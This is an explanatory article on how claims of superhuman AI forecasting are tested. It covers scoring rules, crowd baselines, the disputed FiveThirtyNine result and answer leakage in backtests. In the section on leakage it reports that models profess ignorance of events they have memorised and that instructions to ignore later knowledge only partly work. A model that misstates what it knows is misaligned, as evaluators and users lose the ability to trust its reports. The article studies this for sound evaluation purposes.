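# Claims of superhuman AI forecasting and how they have been tested

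## How probability forecasts are scored and compared

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events that no standard statistical model covers, such as whether a ceasefire will hold or a minister will resign. People have competed at it for years in tournaments and on public websites. Since 2024, several developers have claimed that programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, forecast as well as or better than skilled people. The meaning of such a claim depends heavily on how the tester scored the forecasts and which people the program was compared with.

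### Questions and forecasts

A forecasting question is about a future event and is precise enough that everyone can later agree on the answer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a test of AI forecasters, uses an example much like "Will US core inflation be above 3% next month?" Core inflation excludes food and energy prices. The full question would name the price index, the agency that publishes it and the date on which someone looks up the figure. That look-up is called the question's resolution. The question resolves Yes if the figure is above 3% and No otherwise.

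Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that inflation will exceed 3%, and it comes in at 2.9%. The forecaster may have reasoned badly or may have been unlucky. We cannot tell which from one question, so tests use dozens or hundreds.

The date of a forecast also matters, because someone who answers the evening before the statistics come out knows more than someone who answered three weeks earlier. Some platforms average a person's score over the time the question was open, so a forecast that stood for two days counts twice as much as one that stood for a day. Others score everyone's forecast as it stood at one moment. Either method can work, but a comparison between a person and a program is only fair if both answered at about the same time.

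### Who collects the forecasts

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people post forecasts on subjects from geopolitics to AI. It publishes combinations of these forecasts and runs regular contests between AI programs and people.

The company Good Judgment grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project competed in a tournament of 100 to 150 questions a year that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Each year roughly the top 1% of forecasters joined a group of "super-forecasters", according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). The company now sells superforecasters' predictions and training.

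The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers include Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents serves as a forecast of about 80%. Manifold works similarly with play money.

Several of these bodies have money at stake. A cheap program as good as a superforecaster would threaten Good Judgment's product. Metaculus supplies forecasts to partner organisations, and market operators depend on people wanting to trade. Companies that build AI forecasters, such as Mantic and FutureSearch, gain when their systems look better than their rivals'. Much of the best data comes from these organisations, so it makes more sense to check how they chose the questions and the human opponents than to ignore the data.

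### The Brier score

The usual measure of a set of forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle how to grade weather forecasts, an argument that had by then gone on for more than half a century. For yes-or-no questions the modern version is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes, and o is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. Lower is better. Suppose three people answer four questions: a careful forecaster, a bold one, and one who says 50% to everything. Each cell below gives the forecast and then the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

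| Question | Outcome | Careful | Bold | Always 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core inflation above 3% next month? | Yes | 80%: 0.04 | 100%: 0 | 50%: 0.25 |
| Protests in Niger up at least 10%? | No | 30%: 0.09 | 0%: 0 | 50%: 0.25 |
| Share index higher in a month? | Yes | 60%: 0.16 | 100%: 0 | 50%: 0.25 |
| Finance minister gone by New Year? | No | 10%: 0.01 | 90%: 0.81 | 50%: 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.075** | **0.2025** | **0.25** |

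The bold forecaster was perfect three times, but one confident mistake brought their total close to that of the forecaster who never leaned either way. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Picking probabilities at random is worse, averaging 0.33.

Some studies, including *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. It adds the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Scores from two papers can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

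### Why "percent accuracy" misleads

Averaging the probabilities a forecaster gave to what actually happened produces a percentage, which is easier to grasp than a Brier score, but the average can rank forecasters differently. In the table, the careful forecaster gave the true outcomes 80%, 70%, 60% and 90%, an average of 75%. The bold forecaster gave them 100%, 100%, 100% and 10%, an average of 77.5%. The bold forecaster therefore ranks higher on this measure, despite having a worse Brier score.

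Scoring forecasts by the average probability they put on the truth rewards exaggeration in general, not only on these four questions. Suppose you believe there is a 70% chance that inflation will exceed 3%. If you say 70%, the average probability you can expect to put on the truth is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If you say 100%, it is 0.7. With a belief of q and a stated probability of p, the expected result is (1 − q) + p(2q − 1). This is a straight line in p, so the best report is always 0 or 1. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show this in *Properization*, where they give the measure as an example of an improper score.

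Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q but reports p has an expected penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. Because honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other report beats the honest one in expectation, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

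"Accuracy" can also mean the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the outcome that occurred. This measure is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit, so it discards most of the information in a probability. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported 87.7% accuracy for its program and 87.0% for a human crowd without defining "accuracy".

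Metaculus also uses the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. It is strictly proper too, but it penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. When the probability given to the true outcome falls from 1% to 0.1%, the Brier penalty hardly changes, while the logarithmic penalty rises by half, from 4.6 to 6.9, and becomes infinite at 0%.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for honest probabilities, but a contestant who wants to finish first may prefer to gamble. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test about US politics in 2025, taken in 2023, when the presidential election looks like a toss-up. A contestant could assume one winner and answer every other question to match. This fails completely half the time, but otherwise it produces an excellent score and a much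 better chance of finishing first than calibrated answers would give.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is desirable, and developers can often improve it after the fact with a fitted adjustment such as Platt scaling, but it is weak evidence of skill by itself. If core inflation has been above 3% in four months out of ten, someone who says 40% every month will be calibrated as long as that pattern lasts, but their forecasts won't distinguish the months when inflation exceeds 3% from the rest. Someone who says 90% before every month when inflation exceeds 3% and 10% before every other month is badly calibrated, since the 90% events always happen, but has an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Paleka and colleagues warn that a useful forecaster can lose to a useless one when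 they are judged on calibration alone.

Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as sharpness subject to calibration. Sharp forecasts concentrate probability on particular outcomes. The Brier score rewards both sharpness and calibration.

### Why scores from different questions do not compare

Even a forecaster who knows the exact chance q of an event scores q(1 − q) on average, which is the part of the formula above that nobody can remove. It is largest when q is 50%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI forecasting bots incoming* illustrates this with two kinds of question that people bet on at Manifold. On a coin flip, the right forecast is 50%, and it scores 0.25. On whether a twenty-sided die will land on one chosen number, the right forecast is 5%, and it scores 0.0475 on average. The second score looks about five times better, though neither forecaster has any insight. The commenter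 adds that people on Manifold often bet on events that have already happened, which lowers the site's overall score towards zero.

On real questions, too, a Brier score alone cannot show whether the forecasts were poor or the questions were hard. Critics called Metaculus' record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI close to chance, referring to a score of 0.237 that Metaculus traced to a small subset of the questions. The score on all 64 was 0.207, still not far below the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, score worse than 0.207 on questions with a true probability between about 30% and 70%. In its simulations, a crowd forecast that gave the true probability for every question still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

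For this reason, training slides from NOAA, the US weather agency, warn against comparing Brier scores from different samples. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores can be compared directly only when the forecasts cover exactly the same set of situations. They describe a partial fix called the skill score. For Brier scores, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to that of a simple reference forecast. The coin-flipper and the die-roller both correctly get a skill of zero. But the result depends on the choice of reference, and skill scores are generally not proper, though the gain from exaggerating becomes negligible over many independent questions.

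The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that ForecastBench's original superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common. The institute therefore uses difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, which correct for how hard each question was. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* sets out a cleaner method, which compares two forecasters only on questions that both answered. In that analysis, one program ranked 40th among the programs but first when Metaculus compared each program with its professional forecasters. Part of the difference came from the program's very bad forecast about a music award, on a question the professionals had not answered, and Metaculus attributed the rest to noise.

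### Which humans

The general public is the easiest commonly used baseline to beat. Karger and colleagues surveyed people with little or no forecasting experience and took the median answer to each question, so even this baseline is a kind of crowd forecast.

Active users of a forecasting platform are harder to beat, but the result depends heavily on who counts as active. According to Metaculus' review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), one program in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup ranked 23rd against 539 people, inside the top 5%, and also 23rd against the 42 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, slightly below the middle.

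A single superforecaster is an even tougher test. However, superforecasters are identified by their past results, which were partly due to luck, so their later forecasts are likely but not certain to be good.

The Metaculus Community Prediction combines users' forecasts into a time-weighted median. The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to people with good records, and on the 64 AI questions it scored 0.182 against the Community Prediction's 0.207. A team of superforecasters goes further by excluding weaker forecasters. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) found, using data from the IARPA tournament, that crowds of higher-ranked forecasters substantially outperformed crowds that included lower-ranked ones. For its contests with AI, Metaculus pays ten Pro forecasters and uses the median of their forecasts.

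A liquid market, one with plenty of active trading, usually ranks at the top. Traders can make money by correcting a price that is wrong, and a liquid market has enough people trying to do so. A market with five traders may not. It is less clear than the rest of the ranking whether a liquid market beats a good team of superforecasters, and the answer probably varies by subject.

### Why a crowd beats most of its members

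Suppose we average the answers of the three forecasters in the table. On the inflation question, the average of 80%, 100% and 50% is about 77%. Over all four questions, the averaged forecast scores 0.116, which is worse than the careful forecaster's 0.075 but better than the other two forecasters' 0.2025 and 0.25.

Part of this is arithmetic. The three individual scores average 0.176, and the pooled forecast had to do at least that well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the proof, which relies on the fact that, when errors are squared, one large error adds more to the score than several small ones with the same total. The gain equals the average variance of the individual forecasts around their mean, here 0.059, so pooling identical forecasts gains nothing.

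The arithmetic guarantees only that the crowd beats its members' average score. The crowd usually beats most of its members too, because of how their errors combine. Each person's error has a part that everyone shares (perhaps they all read the same misleading article about petrol prices) and a part peculiar to that person. If the personal parts are independent, averaging a hundred people's forecasts cuts the variance from those parts to a hundredth but leaves the shared part unchanged. An individual can beat such a crowd on any one question, often easily, but doing so over two hundred questions requires personal errors close to zero or knowledge that most of the crowd lacks. The review *Forecasting* (2020) calls the simple average surprisingly robust and says its quality depends on individual expertise and the diversity of the crowd.

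"Better than a human forecaster" and "better than the crowd" are different claims, and the second is much harder to establish. Phan and colleagues claimed that their program was better than human forecasters and roughly level with crowds. They then called it superhuman because, they reasoned, crowds mostly are superhuman. Beating a crowd is also different from beating the best human forecasters. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025), leading models appeared to beat a human crowd but clearly trailed a group of experts. The same paper notes that language models' forecasts also improve with averaging, so a program that pools many runs of a model and outscores one person has a crowd's advantage over an individual, in addition to any skill it has.

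## The September 2024 claim and its reception

Phan and colleagues' 87.7% came from a program called FiveThirtyNine. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that works on risks from AI, released it on 8 September 2024 in reply to Nate Silver, the election forecaster who founded the website FiveThirtyEight. On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Silver had estimated that AI would need "15 or 20 [years]" to become superhuman at forecasting. Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*.

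Cowen's guess now looks much better than the other. In mid-2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the best programs and the best human superforecasters had become too close to tell apart. But Phan and colleagues said a superhuman forecaster already existed in September 2024, and they put it online for anyone to try.

### How FiveThirtyNine worked

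FiveThirtyNine was a fairly simple scaffold, meaning a program that runs a language model's searches and prompts. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user typed in a question, such as whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 presidential election, and the program went through these steps:

1. The prompt told GPT-4o to behave like an AI that is superhuman at forecasting, and asked it for search queries that might turn up useful news and opinion articles.
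2. The program ran the searches and passed the articles to the model.
3. GPT-4o wrote a summary of the key facts, drawing on the articles and on what it had learned in training.
4. It listed reasons for and against a Trump victory and weighed each by its strength and salience.
5. It combined the reasons into a tentative probability, correcting for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational.
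6. It checked whether that number made sense, moved it up or down if necessary, and gave a final probability, in this case 52%.

Phan and colleagues did not train GPT-4o further for forecasting, so any skill the program had came from the ordinary model, the prompt and the articles. They describe no step in which the model estimates how often similar events have happened before or extends a trend. A forecast took seconds, and they estimated that it cost several orders of magnitude less than a prediction market.

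They backtested the program on 177 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known, such as whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. To keep the answers from the model, they relied on GPT-4o's reported knowledge cutoff of October 2023 and let the program read only articles published before a certain date.

The Metaculus crowd's 87.0% is well within the 1.4-point margin around FiveThirtyNine's 87.7%, so the result is a tie, and Phan and colleagues described it as one. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement's version on the forum LessWrong, guessed that the undefined "accuracy" was the average probability given to what happened, a measure that rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence.

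### From a tie to "superhuman"

Even if the 87.7% figure is exactly right and the test had no flaws, calling the program superhuman depends on Phan and colleagues' premise that crowds of forecasters are mostly superhuman.

The conclusion follows if "superhuman" means more accurate than almost any one person. But the Metaculus crowd had been superhuman in that sense for years, and nobody took this to mean that forecasting no longer needed people. In chess, the word means that programs beat the best living players. The forecasting program tied with a crowd that anyone can join. The test on 177 questions did not include a selected team of strong forecasters, so it does not show whether such a team would beat the program.

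Phan and colleagues said that they weren't claiming superiority in every respect. They compared FiveThirtyNine with image classifiers. Researchers call these superhuman at ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, even though specially altered images still fool them. The comparison is a reasonable reply to the objection that the program fails on strange questions, but it doesn't address doubts about the test score itself, which most of the later criticism raised.

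The announcement was confident, but it listed many weaknesses. The program would answer questions that made no sense. It had no information about events discussed only on the social network X. Its probabilities were sometimes inconsistent with one another, and nobody had tested it on financial markets. It also did poorly on recent events and on questions about to resolve, because GPT-4o's training had ended long before. Unless an article corrected it, the model treated Joe Biden as still running for president.

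The last weakness is hard to reconcile with a claim on Twitter by Dan Hendrycks, the center's director and a co-author, that AI forecasters would "soon automate most prediction markets". Markets have to keep a sensible price until the day a question resolves, and Phan and colleagues said their program was weak at this.

### The first days

Hendrycks' Twitter thread had more than half a million views within two days. *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*, published by the technology news site The Decoder, reported the result and several of the stated weaknesses but none of the outside criticism. The article also described FiveThirtyNine as surpassing groups of human forecasters, although the result was a tie.

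Forecasters and AI researchers were much less impressed. On LessWrong, the first serious question was whether the search engine's date filter had kept out articles written or updated after the events. Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on AI forecasting, ran the published code on a newer set of questions and found the program's forecasts much less accurate than the crowd's. Several commenters said they would wait for forecasts of future events. A member of the Metaculus team invited Hendrycks to enter the program in the site's contest for AI forecasters and offered to pay the model's running costs.

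A few readers responded positively, and one called the program's reasoning "frighteningly competent". One commenter was annoyed that Hendrycks had left the Twitter thread up after the first objections, and thought the episode would damage the reputation of AI safety research. Another replied that researchers need time to look into serious criticism, and suggested one to two weeks for a first response.

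People on Manifold bet on whether anyone would find "substantive issues" with the claim before 2025. The market soon attracted a lot of trading by Manifold's standards, and its price showed that traders were confident there were flaws. This is weak evidence on its own, because the traders were reading the same objections as everyone else and whoever settled the bet had to judge what counted as "substantive issues". Metaculus later described the methodology as "highly contested" in *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*.

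### FutureSearch's review of four papers

The most detailed criticism came from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, in a LessWrong post about FiveThirtyNine and three other papers from 2024. FutureSearch began the post by declaring a conflict of interest, because much of its own work would be obsolete if a chatbot with a thin layer of prompts could forecast at a superhuman level.

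FutureSearch proposed calling an AI forecaster superhuman if it consistently outperforms the crowd forecast on a large enough number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform, and human-level if it only matches the crowd. By that definition, the tie with the crowd that Phan and colleagues called superhuman would be human-level, even if every number in the FiveThirtyNine announcement is correct.

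One reader objected that comparing programs with the crowd sets the bar unfairly high, since the crowd itself routinely performs at a superhuman level. FutureSearch agreed that the bar was high but gave two reasons for keeping it. A few especially keen and able people perform at roughly the crowd's level, depending on how one measures it, and the papers under review had made the comparison themselves by claiming to match or beat the crowd. The second reason seems decisive for judging these papers, though it doesn't settle what "superhuman" ought to mean. Another reader suggested that the crowd beats individuals partly because it gives more weight to recent forecasts. If so, a program could match the crowd partly by having more recent news than most of its members.

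The three other papers had problems of their own:

- *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, took the median forecast of 12 language models, nine of which could not search the web, and found it statistically equivalent to a human crowd on 31 questions. "Equivalent" meant that the Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster with 0.27 would have counted as its equal, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.
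- *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi and colleagues, was in FutureSearch's view by far the best of the four. Its system scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. The abstract described this as nearing the crowd, but elsewhere in the paper Halawi and colleagues had treated a difference of 0.02 as large.
- *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, by Elvis Hsieh and colleagues, used Manifold questions that resolved within two weeks. FutureSearch suspected that many of them had few traders, which would make the human forecasts easy to beat. In a sample of the system's reasoning, the model had failed to find the data it needed and made up the base rates.

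FiveThirtyNine was the simplest of the four, using only two GPT-4o prompts and the most basic kind of search by FutureSearch's count. FutureSearch thought this made the claim less plausible, because finding good information is hard for language models and forecasting well is even harder. It also pointed out that the program beat the crowd only after its probabilities were statistically adjusted, and asked whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted the same way.

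FutureSearch concluded that AI forecasters could already be better than average or even experienced human forecasters, but thought it very unlikely that any existing system came close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users. The conflict of interest matters more for this conclusion than for the criticisms above. Anyone can check that 0.19 plus 0.081 is more than 0.25, but the conclusion also relied on anecdotes and on the company's own preliminary tests, which it said were not rigorous enough for a paper.

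FutureSearch also made a mistake. Its post first said that Phan and colleagues had compared their program with the average of five randomly chosen human forecasts instead of with the crowd. A reader questioned this, and the company withdrew the claim on 12 September. The technical report did not make clear whose five forecasts were sampled for each question, but the more natural reading is that the program answered each question five times.

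### Trying the demo

FiveThirtyNine was free to use, so readers could ask it their own questions. One asked for the probability that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. The second probability cannot be lower than the first, because if Iran has a weapon before 2030, it also has one before 2040. Another reader wondered whether a treaty or a shortage of nuclear material in the 2030s could explain the drop, but the question about 2040 also covered the years before 2030.

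A computational physicist who spent longer with the demo found the same problem. The program's probability sometimes fell from one decade to the next as the deadline moved towards 2100, partly because of noise. When asked five times about 2030, the program gave answers between 30% and 33%, but for 2090 its answers ranged from 30% to 60%.

The physicist then asked how likely the men's 100-metre record, Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds, was to fall below various times by 2030. The program gave a 15% chance that someone would beat Bolt's time, which could be defended. But it rated a time under 7 seconds about ten times as likely as one under 8, which is impossible because any time under 7 seconds is also under 8. It also gave a 1 in 100,000 chance of a time below 0.1 seconds, which would require running at about three times the speed of sound.

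Alexander tried the program for Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024). He asked whether Próspera, a privately run town in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 residents in 2027. The program found many interesting articles but never established the town's population or growth rate. It gave a 35% chance, which Alexander found reasonable, but it gave the same answer when he asked about 100,000 residents in 2028. It also gave a 55% chance that Biden would still be president in October 2025, with much reasoning about his age, although he had already left the race.

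The Iran answers are only weak evidence against a program that claims to be accurate on average. They show that at least one of the three forecasts was wrong, but not that any was badly wrong. The forecasts for 2030 and 2040 could both be within 2.5 percentage points of the truth, and an error of that size adds only 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. The Próspera answer is more serious. If the true chance of 100,000 residents is close to zero, a forecast of 35% adds about 0.12 to the expected score, while a sensible person's forecast would add almost nothing.

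Even so, one such error in every ten questions would add only about 0.012 to the average score. Spot checks can't show how common these errors are, because the people who chose the questions were trying to make the program fail. Some of their questions, such as whether a sprinter would break the sound barrier, are not the kind people ask on Metaculus. However, Phan and colleagues had advertised probabilities for "any user-entered query" and gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 as an example. Their test could not cover questions like that, because it needed events whose outcomes were known by September 2024.

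The physicist also tested whether the searches affected the forecasts. FiveThirtyNine gave an 18% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and the same prompt in ChatGPT without any articles gave 20%. A plain request for an analysis and a number gave 35%. FiveThirtyNine and the plain request both gave an 85% chance that China would land people on the Moon before 2050. Two questions are far too few to show that the articles and the special prompt made no difference, especially when repeated runs can vary so much, but Phan and colleagues' announcement included no such comparison.

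The most informative check was a small live test. On 16 September the physicist took ten questions closing soon, five from Manifold and five from Metaculus, and recorded the site's forecast and FiveThirtyNine's for each. All ten have since resolved.

| Question | Site's forecast | FiveThirtyNine | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jimmy Carter reaches 100? | 95% | 35% | Yes |
| US central bank cuts rates by more than 0.25 points in September? | 52% | 15% | Yes |
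| Congress impeaches Biden in his first term? | 1.4% | 7% | No |
| Manchester City top of the league on 1 October? | 82% | 85% | No |
| Vance and Walz shake hands at their debate? | 83% | 65% | Yes |
| Dollar worth 0.935 euros before October? | 1% | 65% | No |
| US declares an mpox emergency before October? | 5% | 20% | No |
| Deaths in a clash between China and the US or its partners before October? | 1% | 30% | No |
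| California's AI bill SB 1047 becomes law before October? | 50% | 75% | No |
| Russia completely bans YouTube before October? | 2% | 60% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.12** | **0.35** | |

The site was closer to the truth on every question, and FiveThirtyNine did worse than someone who said 50% each time. Ten questions chosen by one critic can't show how good the program was overall, and Phan and colleagues had said it did poorly on short-term questions like these. Still, some of its errors were so large that a forecaster with crowd-level skill would be unlikely to make them. One involved the dollar, which stood at about 0.90 euros with two weeks to go and rarely moves by 4% in that time.

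### The authors' defence

The most damaging charge was that answers had leaked into the test. A Manifold user called AdamK, presumably the co-author Adam Khoja, pointed out that critics had overlooked some of the safeguards. The LessWrong commenter who had first raised the problem then checked the code and confirmed that it looked for tags showing when a page was last updated. But the commenter doubted that these tags were reliable, and offered to bet that the program would do worse than advertised on future events.

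Paleka and colleagues later credited Phan and colleagues with filtering out articles that obviously contained information from after the forecast date, but found that the filter missed some. They also found that it can make the program look more accurate than it is by removing articles that would have misled forecasters at the time. For example, a newspaper might report in March that a minister is safe, then update the page in May when the minister resigns. Human forecasters in March would have read the misleading version, but the filter discards the whole page, so the program makes its forecast without it.

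Hendrycks defended the word "superhuman" in the comments under the Manifold market, which also included a few details about how the team had picked its 177 questions. Far fewer people saw replies like these than saw the original Twitter thread, and the replies did not include a new test on future events.

The two versions of the announcement differ in wording. The LessWrong version describes FiveThirtyNine simply as "an AI forecasting bot" and uses the argument from crowds to conclude only that it is superhuman "in a similar sense", with a pointer to the limitations. The Center for AI Safety has kept the stronger version, titled *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, on its website without a correction or retraction.

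## How answers leak into tests on past events

Phan and colleagues tested FiveThirtyNine on events that had already happened. In such a backtest, the tester picks a past date, tries to limit the program to what people knew on that date, and asks it to predict what happened next. The tester can score the predictions immediately because the outcomes are already known.

Developers have good reasons to test on past events. A developer who changes a prompt can run the old and new versions on all 2,386 questions in Bench to the Future 3, FutureSearch's current backtest. FutureSearch points out that nobody can rerun last quarter of a live tournament with the old prompt. Large samples also reveal small improvements. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) report that their backtest of 1,417 questions can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier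 score.

Testers who use past events have to hide answers that are already public. Information from after the forecast date can reach the program through its training, its searches or the questions themselves. This leakage usually improves the program's score but not the scores of the people it is compared with, because they made their forecasts before the event.

### What the model remembers

A language model may remember an event that happened before its knowledge cutoff. Phan and colleagues relied on a cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4o. Danny Halawi objected that GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives. That happened in late October 2023, and the Metaculus data included a question about it. "October 2023" could include late October, so the example doesn't prove that the stated cutoff was wrong. But a tester who took the cutoff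 to mean the start of October would score this memory as a forecast.

A model may have learned about an event in training even if it denies this when asked. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it was not aware of such a meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, in San Francisco. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

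Companies publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and the date may cover only the main stage of training. Later stages can add newer material. A chatbot's standing instructions can also reveal later events. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, although the only firm limit is the model's release date.

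Halawi also ran FiveThirtyNine's published code, with the same models, prompts and search, on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The program's Brier score was 0.195, about halfway between the crowd's 0.141 and the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

This is strong evidence against crowd-level skill, but it doesn't show why the first test went so much better. Memorization is an obvious possible explanation, since GPT-4o's training data was much less likely to include the outcomes of the newer questions. But the two sets of questions may also have differed in subject and difficulty, and with only 177 questions, the original tie may have been partly luck. Halawi kept the program's search tool, so articles could still have leaked answers in the rerun, in which case 0.195 overstates the program's skill. To separate these explanations, someone would have to rerun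 the original questions with a model whose training ended earlier. One LessWrong reader found the rerun's result so bad that they wanted someone else to check the method.

Testers can tell a model to ignore what it knows, but this only partly worked when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it with nine models and 477 questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They told each model to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared its scores on events it could remember with its scores on events after its training. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models have read so much about elections and wars.

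Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Among models trained to reason at length, nearly 99% of the written reasoning did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger gap in Brier score than the others (0.097 against 0.067). In another comparison, Li and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model and GPT-5.1 on questions from late 2024. The DeepSeek model had probably seen the answers in training, and GPT-5.1 had not. DeepSeek did better on these questions (0.136 against 0.204, where lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both.

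Part of that difference may arise because DeepSeek's training data extended later and so included more about the months leading up to the events. Such background knowledge can mislead the usual test for leakage, which compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to the crowd, on the older half of their questions, a pattern the usual test would have wrongly treated as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of backtest scores can separate memory from up-to-date background knowledge without an outside reference, such as a comparable model known to be clean.

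They also explain why a faint memory can do so much damage. Suppose a leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability h to the outcome o:

p = (1 − w)h + wo

If a model would forecast 40% without leaked information and the event happens, its Brier penalty is 0.36, the square of its 0.6 error. A partial memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, reduces the penalty by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, a leak that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome leaves (1 − w) times the original error. Because the Brier score squares the error, the leak removes a share w(2 − w) of the penalty.

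To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents included the outcomes. That copy's Brier score was better than the other's by about 0.01 with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and only 0.010 on the easiest, so memory helps most on surprising events, where a good score looks most impressive.

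Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 showed a sign of leakage. Its advantage over real-time forecasts by older GPT models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. A comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. Five models that had looked suspicious on the usual test showed no significant leakage, but for these the method could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. Claims about forecasting skill often depend on much smaller differences.

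### Old pages with new text

Most forecasting programs also search the web, and testers usually limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. The LessWrong commenter who first questioned the FiveThirtyNine result tried this with one of Phan and colleagues' own examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The commenter searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and limited the results to pages from before 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022, and the publication date in the page's code was also from 2022, but the text included updates from 19 April 2024, the day of an Israeli strike. FiveThirtyNine's code also checked for update dates, so this article may not have reached the model.

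This was the first search the commenter tried, and later work shows that such leaks are common. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collected about 100 pages for each of 393 Metaculus questions, with Google's date limit set to the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages and agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample of 134. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

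The new information got in in several ways:

- A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023. It came up for a question from 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024.
- For the same question, Google returned an article from 2016 with nothing new in its main text. A box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
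- A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which all but answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Live data can also leak answers. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) used a search service to look up information about a company's shares with a date limit of July 2024, and got the share price from July 2025.

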